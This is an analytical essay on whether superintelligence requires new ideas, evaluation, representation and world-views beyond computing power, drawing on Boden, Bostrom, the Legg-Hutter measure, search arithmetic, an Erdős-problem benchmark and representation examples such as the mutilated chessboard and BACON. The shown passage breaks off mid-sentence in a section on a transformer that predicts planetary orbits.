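# What superintelligence requires beyond hardware: new ideas, evaluation, representation and world-views

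## What it means to count as superintelligent

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that far outdoes humans at thinking. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an early version of the idea, a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Writers disagree about what would qualify. Some require only that the machine beat humans at nearly everything, by whatever means. Others think greater speed would not be enough, and that the machine would also need original ideas of the highest order, good judgement of ideas, good ways of representing problems and a rich view of the world.

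Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, said in a 2016 Oxford University Press interview, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, that AI could equal human intelligence in principle but probably would not in practice. She thought much greater computing power and data storage would certainly come but would not be enough: "We need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware."

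The claim that superintelligence requires new ideas can mean two things. It can mean that the builders need ideas, because nobody will reach superintelligence just by buying bigger computers. Or it can mean that the machine itself must produce powerful ideas to count as superintelligent. Neither claim implies the other. Natural selection produced people who have ideas, though the process itself involved none. And engineers might need a great deal of insight to build a machine that never has an original thought.

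Boden was talking about what researchers would have to do, not setting a test that a machine must pass to count as superintelligent. In the same answer in the Oxford University Press interview, she said that AI of a truly human level would have to wait for a full theory of how the human mind works in every respect. Her book of the same year, *AI: Its Nature and Future*, is also sceptical about what researchers will manage. Its last chapter deals with the "Singularity", the supposed moment at which machines overtake human intelligence. According to Physics World's review of the book, *An artificial threat?* (2016), Boden argues that the Singularity may be possible in theory but is effectively never going to happen in practice. The review also reports her view that any general AI will almost certainly need a combination of existing approaches, such as neural networks and logic-based programming,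 and probably some that nobody has yet found.

Few people dispute the remark when it is read that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was much more optimistic than Boden about the arrival of superintelligence, but Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also says that it takes software as well as hardware. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligence, similarly concedes that more computing hardware may not always make an AI smarter, though over the last decade it often has.

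The main disagreement is over how large the missing ideas are. Boden wanted a full theory of the mind. Bostrom thought builders could imitate the way the brain learns, which might take as few as two or three learning rules, a suitable starting architecture and a rich stream of sensory input. He thought the machine could then learn the rest roughly as a child does. Ten years after Boden's interview, the evidence seems to support the smaller estimate. Psychology is still far from complete, yet *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to match a typical person across the board. Its examples of recent AI work include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two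 weeks. This doesn't refute Boden, who was speaking of *truly* human-level AI, but it suggests that builders have so far needed much less than a complete theory of human psychology.

Boden's earlier work is more useful for the claim about the machine's own ideas. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), she asked what a program would need to be creative, meaning to produce ideas that are novel, surprising and valuable. She distinguished programs that combine familiar ideas, programs that explore a given style of thinking and programs that transform it. She named domain expertise and the valuation of results as the two bottlenecks.

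Domain expertise matters because somebody has to map out a set of possible ideas before a program can search it usefully. She cites a program that improvised jazz in the style of Charlie Parker. Its programmer was an accomplished saxophonist, and she argues that without that skill he could not have picked out the right motifs or judged how to use them. Valuation means knowing which results are worth keeping. AM, an early program that generated mathematical concepts, had built-in rules of thumb for "interestingness", but it still produced many more useless items than powerful ideas, and its ratings were often wrong by human standards.

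The two bottlenecks make each other worse, because subtle evaluation takes a lot of expertise. They are most limiting when a program changes its own rules. The standards implicit in the old rules will not fully fit what the new rules produce, so the program needs new standards when it has the least to base them on. Boden found very few programs at the time that could both transform their rules and evaluate the results, but she saw no reason in principle why later ones could not.

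Her paper is about creativity, though, and does not discuss superintelligence. Anyone who uses it to argue that a superintelligence must have original ideas and be able to judge them must also assume that nothing uncreative could count as superintelligent. Whether that assumption is true depends on what "superintelligent" means.

### The main definitions

Bostrom's 1998 definition comes closest to supplying the premise that superintelligence requires more than hardware. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most capable people "in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". Creativity and wisdom sound very much like the capacities in dispute. The definition leaves almost everything else open, including whether the intellect runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and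 whether it is conscious.

Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom denies that they are intellects and points out that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". So a superintelligence needs more than a record of great discoveries. It has to be one mind of some sort, and it has to be good at nearly everything else too.

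In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dropped the list and defined a superintelligence by performance alone, as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". He had probably not changed his mind about creativity and wisdom. In his 2009 answer to the website Edge's question *What Will Change Everything?*, he was still using "intelligence" for a wide range of capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. More likely, he counted these among the domains of interest and saw no need to list them separately.

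However, the phrase "virtually all" in the shorter wording allows exceptions without specifying them, so a machine that beat everyone at everything except, say, founding new sciences might still qualify. The definition also relies on an idea of cognitive performance that the book does not define precisely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the book's argument, treats this as its biggest problem and finds three quite different conceptions of intelligence in it.

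People who favour a performance standard have an answer to the worry about vagueness. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity, but argues that the same is true of animal intelligence, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees is still plain. A machine could likewise have many limitations and still far surpass humans. This seems right as a point about the word, since one can recognise an enormous lead without an agreed scale. The comparison is less helpful in explaining what the lead consists of. Humans may have surpassed chimpanzees precisely because they form new concepts and build shared pictures of the world, in which case the example partly supports those who think these abilities, rather than performance, should define superintelligence.

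Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make the standard more concrete. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify. A system that matched human experts in every domain without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI, though the researchers say it would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence.

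Comparing machines with humans is difficult because humans keep improving their tools. If people could use any future tool, no machine could ever qualify as superintelligent, because they could answer any challenge by first building a superintelligence and then asking it. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the humans to the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Under their definition, a superintelligent system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. It must also be at least about ten times faster. For example, it would have about one year to outperform 20,000 experts whose work adds up to 200,000 years.

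Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it does equally well alone and with a large group of humans helping it. They set this aside partly because it might be a far higher bar, and partly because the name could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could not improve the system's thinking, they would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. This second reason bears on the dispute about judgement, because a system might be able to solve problems without knowing which ones are worth solving. Their chosen test does not directly measure that knowledge, since it gives the machine and the experts the same problem.

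### The Legg-Hutter score

Behind these informal standards stands a formal one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists who are also among the authors of the DeepMind report, proposed it in 2007 as a universal measure of intelligence. It treats intelligence as average success over every task that a computer could in principle pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over all environments μ in the set E

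- π (pi) is the agent under test. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a world that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. A maze is an environment, and so is a chess opponent.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit, usually 1.
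- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs are 10 and 12 bits long. The simpler one then gets four times the weight of the other. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one gets a total of 4 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.8, in units of the smaller weight. An agent that scores 0.6 and 1.0 gets only 3.4, although its plain average is higher (0.8 versus 0.55). The full measure adds up infinitely many such terms. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program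 in every case.

Genewein and colleagues use the score to define a continuum, not as a literal measure. AGI and ASI are two widely separated regions on this continuum, and its end point is AIXI, an idealised agent that by definition achieves the highest possible score but that no real computer can run. They note that one could narrow the set of tasks to those of current or future human interest, though this would compromise the mathematics somewhat. One reason to do so is that the score gives simpler tasks more weight, so a problem that matters greatly to people but takes a long program to describe adds almost nothing to the total.

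In the formula, π is only a rule for turning past experience into action, and V measures only the rewards that follow. Two agents that always act alike therefore get the same score, even if one reasons from deep principles and the other looks up each response in a gigantic table. No term stands for originality, judgement, representation or a view of the world. An agent may well need some of these to collect the rewards, but they would affect its score only through those rewards.

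### Two senses of "required"

The looked-up response helps to separate two senses in which a capacity can be necessary. A capacity is *required by definition* if a system without it would not count as superintelligent, whatever it achieved. It is *required in practice* if no system with realistic resources could achieve enough to count as superintelligent without it. For an aircraft, flight is required by definition, while a light, strong structure is required in practice, as people learned from designs that crashed.

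Four capacities are candidates:

- *Producing new ideas of the highest order* means changing the stock of concepts one thinks with, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before.
- *Evaluation* means telling good candidate ideas from bad ones, by proof, by experiment or by judgement.
- *Representation* is the form in which a system encodes a problem or the world, and it fixes what the system will find easy or hard to discover.
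- A *world-view* is a connected body of concepts, beliefs and standards of importance, through which a system interprets new evidence.

Of the definitions above, only Bostrom's from 1998 mentions any of these requirements. It explicitly requires scientific creativity, which covers producing new ideas. It also requires "general wisdom", which arguably includes evaluation, though he does not explain what he means by the term. None of the definitions mentions representation or world-views.

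The other definitions can still require new ideas and evaluation indirectly. Having ideas and judging them are intellectual activities, so Good's machine, which surpasses humans at *all* such activities, would have to do both. Bostrom's 2014 definition and the one from Genewein and colleagues imply nearly the same, though "virtually all" allows some exceptions. A research field that works on a hard problem for ten years will usually produce some new concepts, and a machine that reliably beats such fields would need results at least as good.

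But this is a requirement about results, not about the process that produces them. Nearly every definition requires original ideas, which is not very controversial, but none of the definitions here requires an original way of thinking. Even the 1998 definition treats creativity as a *field* in which the machine has to outdo people. Much of the disagreement about whether a superintelligence "must be creative" seems to come from switching between these two meanings of "original".

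Someone who wants the stronger requirement can still argue that the definitions are wrong. The philosopher Ned Block made the classic case in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations. It performs well, but most people are reluctant to call it intelligent. If they are right, the definition needs some condition on a system's inner workings as well as its performance.

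Block's machine is a good argument about the word "intelligent", but it is far too large to be a route to superintelligence. An agent that receives a single yes-or-no signal at each step can have met 2^300 different histories after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No table could hold a response to each. Any real machine that performs as well must store vastly less, so it needs another way to produce the responses it doesn't store. It might use good representations, sound judgement about what to try next, or some method that has no counterpart in human thinking. What it needs in practice can depend on how much computation is available. For example, a machine that can test a billion candidates needs less judgement about which ones to test.

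## What more computing power buys, and where it stops

If a machine that can test more candidates needs less judgement, perhaps one that could test enough of them would need none. Few people defend that idea in its pure form, but there is a serious case that computing power, with fairly simple programs to use it, will be enough for superintelligence.

### The case that hardware is enough

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

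His estimate starts from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract from his book, he reckons that it makes about a million such detections per image and handles about ten images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take:

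1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's computing rate by size gives about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful calculation for its size as the retina. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that when he scaled by the number of neurons instead, he got a figure ten times lower.

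Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one-thirtieth of the brain's power by this measure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. This check is weak because nobody has independently measured Kasparov's efficiency.

Bostrom estimated that imitating a human brain would take 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The low figure applies if programmers can imitate whole groups of neurons as efficiently as they imitate the retina, and the high one if they have to simulate each neuron separately. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose about 10^16 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. If computers double in speed every two years, they will reach the high figure only about 20 years after the low one, even though it is a thousand times larger.

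In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom calculated that the fastest supercomputer would reach even the high figure before 2019, and the American supercomputer Summit did pass 10^17 operations per second in 2018. Summit was not intelligent, and Bostrom had warned that the hardware "leaves the software problem". At most, the estimates indicate how much computing power would be enough for a machine already running the right program.

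The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a reason to think that computing power also helps with the software. He finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes their program.

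Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to write programs that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the general methods of search and learning, and let the machine discover the rest.

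In theory, the ideal agent AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score without special knowledge of any subject. In Genewein and colleagues' description, it starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, with simpler descriptions given a higher probability. AIXI updates these probabilities after each observation and chooses the actions that earn the most reward on average across all the descriptions. It explores sensibly without special instructions because useful information leads to more reward later.

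No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have written algorithms that approximate it and are certain to improve with more computation. Nobody has to give these algorithms taste, concepts or a picture of the world. So if computation were unlimited, hardware would be very nearly enough.

### Why blind search runs out

Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions of these algorithms need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to make steady gains in intelligence.

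In chess, the number of positions a program must examine grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one half-move ahead (a move by one player) means examining about 35 positions. Looking two half-moves ahead means examining 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and looking eight ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion. In general, looking *d* half-moves ahead means examining about 35^d positions.

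Suppose that the program now gets a computer 1,000 times as fast. The number of extra half-moves it can search is:

log(1000) / log(35) ≈ 1.9

So a thousandfold increase in computing power lets the program search slightly less than one more move by each player. A billionfold increase adds 5.8 half-moves. A game of 40 moves on each side has 80 half-moves, and 35^80 is about 10^123, so no computer will ever search a whole game this way.

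The same thing happens to a program that imitates AIXI by testing every possible description of the world. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. If every description takes equally long to test, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle descriptions only about ten bits longer, which is little more than the length of one typed letter.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic domain. They credit breakthroughs to more efficient search. Even the chess computer Deep Blue needed rules from its programmers for scoring unfinished positions, because it could not look ahead to the end of the game.

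### How assumptions shorten a search, and what they rule out

Some shortcuts speed up a search without changing its answer. Once a chess program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, this roughly doubles the depth the program can reach, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds about 3.9 half-moves rather than 1.9. However, the program gets the full benefit only if it usually looks at the best moves first, which requires some idea of which moves are good.

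Other shortcuts are riskier. For example, a program might consider only the three most promising moves in each position. It could then look almost 26 half-moves ahead by examining 2.3 trillion positions, the same number the exhaustive program needed to look eight half-moves ahead. But if the winning move is a queen sacrifice that the program ranks tenth, it will never find that move. A faster computer would let it search further ahead, but it would still ignore every move outside its top three.

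A more careful program could give unpromising moves a small chance instead of ignoring them. It would then find the sacrifice eventually, but that could take a very long time. If a solution takes six surprising steps, and the program tries the right one only 1% of the time at each step, it will need about a trillion attempts on average. So an assumption can put an answer out of reach in practice without strictly ruling it out.

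This applies as much to learned assumptions as to hand-written ones. A language model has learned from its training data which continuations are plausible, which lets it avoid almost all the nonsense that a blind search would try but also makes some good ideas look implausible. Strong assumptions are most useful on tasks they fit. Genewein and colleagues note that a large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI is certain to win eventually as the range of tasks gets wider.

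Human experts use the same kind of shortcut. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes research on firefighters and other experts, who often recognise a familiar kind of situation and know at once what to do. Novices have to reason through the options and still do worse, because they don't know which facts matter. Sotala argues that AI also cannot reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility, and has to learn regularities in the world instead.

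His discussion of forecasting suggests how much difference this makes with roughly the same hardware. In a forecasting tournament, the best participants, or "superforecasters", had an error score of 0.25 after a year, compared with 0.37 for the others. Perfect forecasts score 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other people predicted events 100 days away. They had no special expertise on most of the questions, and their brains were presumably not much bigger. One technique that helped was breaking a question into the things that would have to happen for the answer to be yes or no.

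None of this refutes Sutton, who argues for learning as well as search and objects to assumptions that people put in by hand. A machine can use computation to improve its own assumptions. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, did this. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search improved on its suggestions, and the program then trained the network on the improved choices, so the next search started from better suggestions.

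This is the best reply to the chess arithmetic, and I think it is right about chess, where a bigger computer can give a program better judgement as well as deeper search.

In chess, though, a program can determine the winner from the rules, so it can gain reliable experience from as many games as it has time to play.

Elsewhere, training data can run out before computing power does. Genewein and colleagues point to Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed larger models trained on too little data. They also cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can generate more data, but training a model naively on its own output can make it worse. Better results may come from simulations, or from using search to improve a model's output before training on it.

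Sometimes the missing information does not exist anywhere. Weather forecasters have few measurements compared with the many ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors grow over time. A faster computer cannot replace the missing measurements. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that humans are close to them, and the superforecasters' results support him.

A more controversial limit is what Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". On this hypothesis, models that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. More computation would then make them faster and more thorough within the same set of ideas. Alexander Lerchner, who formulated the hypothesis, argues that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world. His argument is philosophical rather than empirical,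 and Genewein and colleagues treat the question as open. They also suggest that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if each system hit the barrier.

### What tenfold growth consists of

How much these limits matter depends partly on how fast computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold each year. This measure counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware, so a program that needs half as much calculation for the same result counts as a doubling. They multiply three growth rates, which would have the following effects if they lasted for ten years:

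| Source of growth | Each year | Over ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| More computation per dollar | 1.5× | 58× |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5× | 9,500× |
| More efficient algorithms | 3× | 59,000× |
| Combined, rounded down | 10× | 10 billion× |

The exact product is 11.25, which they round down because each rate is uncertain. They say the true total could be considerably higher or lower.

Better hardware contributes the least to this estimate, and better algorithms, which are ideas, contribute the most. Without the algorithmic gains, ten years of growth would give a factor of about 550,000 instead of 10 billion. But Genewein and colleagues say that most of these gains came from many small improvements, with only a few breakthroughs. This supports Boden's remark that builders need ideas, though not necessarily that the ideas must be *powerful*.

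Tenfold annual growth in computing power would let the exhaustive chess program search about two-thirds of a half-move deeper each year. AI systems have improved much faster because they do not search exhaustively. Their performance often follows power laws, so it improves fairly predictably each time data, model size and computation are multiplied. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know whether these trends lead to superintelligence. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth gives steady progress of one step a year, whereas if ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues also think that running human-level systems in enormous numbers might be enough for superintelligence, in which case the main question is how long the growth can last.

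### A measured case: 68 open Erdős problems

Mathematics offers a more direct test of what extra computation can achieve. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty.

In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model works without human help or internet access and must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, which ends when it has used $300 of computation or 72 hours of working time.

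Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models it covers, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Epoch AI accidentally gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget for each attempt, because it did not yet know Astra's prices and used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572 each. The larger budget raised the number of problems solved from two to three, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the third solution, which cost $405, out of the official score. Astra might have used the budget differently if it had been told the real amount.

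Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

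All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom correctly conclude that "spending more finds more", but about eleven times the money produced only two and a half times as many solutions. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failed attempts. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none.

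We would expect this uneven pattern if a model's learned assumptions made some proofs easy to find and others very hard. Extra attempts would then help mainly with the problems in between. But the further attempts were not systematic enough to establish this, and there are other explanations. For example, Astra may have found some correct arguments that it could not write out in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof settling a different Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

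The successes did not come from blind search. Problem 548 is to determine how many links a network needs before it must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Erdős and Vera Sós proposed the answer in 1962, and Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Even a 2,000-character proof in a 50-character alphabet is one of about 10^3,398 possible strings. Astra found its proof for $363 because it had learned to avoid almost all such strings.

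The comparison between models also suggests that learned knowledge mattered more than the amount of search. GPT-5.6 Sol could produce about twice as much output as Astra for the same $300, but it solved nothing. The comparison doesn't show whether ideas or hardware made the difference, because the budget covers only what a model uses while it works on a problem, and OpenAI may have used much more computation to train Astra.

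Counting only the successes can also understate the cost of such results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find ten earlier solutions would cost roughly $2,000. If that figure leaves out failed attempts, the search may have cost far more, as Epoch AI's search did.

Many of the remaining problems were soon solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. At least five of the 17 must be problems on which Astra had failed repeatedly. The count includes solutions by any method and at any cost, so it cannot show whether better models or more computation made the difference.

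## Representation: how a problem is encoded decides what can be found

Some problems that an enormous search can't solve become easy when described differently. The best-known example is the mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the right area. The puzzle is whether they can cover the board.

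An intact board can hold dominoes in about 1.8 × 10^17 arrangements if gaps are allowed, and removing two corners still leaves too many for a program to try one by one.

The colours of the squares give a short proof that dominoes can't cover the damaged board. Every domino covers one black square and one white one. The two missing corners are opposite each other and so have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Thirty dominoes would use up the scarcer colour and leave two squares of the same colour. Those squares can't be neighbours, so one more domino can't cover them both.

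The colours add no information about the board. A square is black if its row and column numbers add up to an even number and white otherwise, so a program could work out the colours from coordinates it already had. But the colours keep the argument short, even on a bigger board. With 100 squares on each side, the count is 5,000 of one colour against 4,998 of the other. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that resolution, a standard method of automatic proof, needs exponentially more steps as the board gets wider if it starts from a square-by-square description.

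Encodings other than colouring also work. A program can treat the squares as points in a network and each domino as a pairing of two points, and a standard matching algorithm then solves the puzzle almost at once. No particular insight is required, but solving a large board does in practice require some encoding better than the obvious one. The puzzle does not show whether the machine has to find that encoding for itself.

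### What the program BACON was given

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that programs often got credit for discoveries when their programmers had done the hard part. One of their targets was BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues. It rediscovered several scientific laws, including Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P).

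BACON looked for combinations of quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. With distances in units of the Earth's distance and times in years, the steps look like this:

| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter | What the rules suggest next |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| D | 0.387 | 1 | 5.20 | |
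| P | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 | D and P rise together, so divide |
| D/P | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 | D rises as D/P falls, so multiply |
| D²/P | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 | D²/P rises as D/P falls, so multiply |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | constant: a law |

Three steps are enough only for someone who already has the first two rows. Kepler started with observations of where the planets appeared in the sky, made from a moving Earth. He had to decide to measure from the sun, work out the distances, and suspect that distance and period were the quantities to compare. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter pointed out that he would hardly have needed years of work if he had started with a neat list of distances and periods.

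They also made the stronger claim that one cannot split discovery into a stage that builds the representation and a stage that reasons with it. Which features of a situation matter depends on what one is trying to do, and that can change as the work goes on. A separate module that prepared the data in advance would have to predict which features the reasoning would need.

The critique is convincing about who deserves credit for BACON's result, but it is much weaker as a prediction because it gives no reason why a later program could not build its own representations. Langley and Simon could also reply that they were modelling one stage of discovery, and that it is interesting to learn how simple that stage is.

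*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) turns a similar complaint into a definition. It sets ten conditions for genuine creativity, starting with representing the environment, because a system can generate something new without representing the situation in which it would matter. This makes representation a requirement for creativity by definition. Anyone who extends this definition to superintelligence still has to explain why a machine that got the same results in another way should not count as superintelligent.

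### Expertise as a stock of representations

Research on expertise suggests that representation matters well beyond puzzles. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research in which becoming an expert largely means acquiring good mental representations of a field. These representations let experts instantly recognize familiar situations, as described earlier, and also help them in unfamiliar ones. A firefighter planning a rescue can imagine attaching a harness at different points on a person's body and foresee which ones would put dangerous force on it. Someone who didn't know what to include in the imagined scene could repeat it many times and learn nothing.

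People build these representations through practice, but only if they find out how well they did. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become skilled, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers do not improve much with experience. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Other fields give slow or ambiguous feedback, and some, such as predicting the prices of individual shares, have hardly any stable pattern to learn.

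Sotala argues that this does not count against machines, because they learn representations too. Programmers once had to choose which features of the data a program should use, but deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) now finds most of them automatically. He also expects machines to end up with roughly human-like representations. He argues that an expert's representation picks out the smallest set of cues that leads to the right action, so it is close to the best solution for a human or a machine.

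The last step is doubtful, because using as few cues as possible suits a brain that can attend to only a few things at a time. A machine that can take in ten thousand cues may do better with a representation that no person could use. But the point about feedback seems to apply to machines too, which suggests that their representations will be best where they can check their answers.

### Two supposed limits on what machines can represent

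Lerchner's "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that models trained on human writing may never form a fundamentally new concept. How serious the barrier would be depends on what counts as fundamentally new. The colouring of the chessboard is a new way to see the puzzle, yet it consists of addition and the distinction between odd and even numbers. Much of mathematics grows this way, through definitions that combine older terms. If such definitions count as new concepts, the barrier looks easy to cross. If they don't, a defender of the hypothesis needs an example of a human concept that arose some other way, and an explanation of how its inventor formed it. Lerchner answers that the inventor experienced the world. But scientists also got new concepts from experiments, and a machine can run experiments even if nobody knows whether it experiences them. Genewein and colleagues expect that future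 systems may train on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Such systems would not depend on text alone, and that dependence is what makes the hypothesis plausible. A more direct test would use historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence locates the difference between people and machines elsewhere. In *Living Together* (2017) he defined an "embodiment factor", which compares how much an intelligence can compute with how much it can communicate:

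embodiment factor = calculations per second / bits communicated per second

If a brain does 10^14 calculations per second, as Moravec estimated, and speech carries 100 bits per second, then a person does a trillion calculations for every bit they communicate. A computer that does 10^12 calculations per second and has a connection of a billion bits per second does only 1,000 calculations per bit. Lawrence thinks this high ratio has shaped human intelligence. Computers can simply send their data, but people can share so little of what they think that they must compress it drastically and rely on a rich picture of what the listener already knows.

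This may well explain why people have the representations they do, but as an argument about which representations machines can have, it faces two difficulties. First, engineers can build a narrow channel into a machine, and they often do, because passing data through a small layer is a standard way to make a network learn a compact description. Second, language models learn from text, which has already been through the human bottleneck. A fast connection could even be an advantage, since a machine that found a good representation could copy it exactly to other machines, whereas people have to teach theirs.

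### What a good representation would be

Neither argument says how to recognise a good representation. "High quality" could mean at least four things, and each has its own test:

- *It makes answers easy to find.* One can compare how much search a problem takes with and without it, as with the chessboard.
- *It contains the right quantities.* Researchers train a very simple program, a linear probe, to read a quantity such as force off a network's internal activity. They score it by R², which is 1 if the readings are perfect and about 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.
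- *The system actually uses those quantities.* Researchers alter one inside the network and see whether the output changes as it should.
- *It carries over to new tasks.* Researchers give the system a little data on a new task and look at how it fills in the rest.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can match on everything anyone has observed and still differ on what would happen if somebody intervened. Researchers therefore cannot tell from good predictions alone which representation a system has.

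### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that accurately predicts planets' positions also learns the physics behind their motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable parameters, small by current standards, and learned from 20 billion tokens (the separate items in its training sequences).

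Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Kepler's methods also predicted orbits very well. What Newton added was a law of force that applied to new problems:

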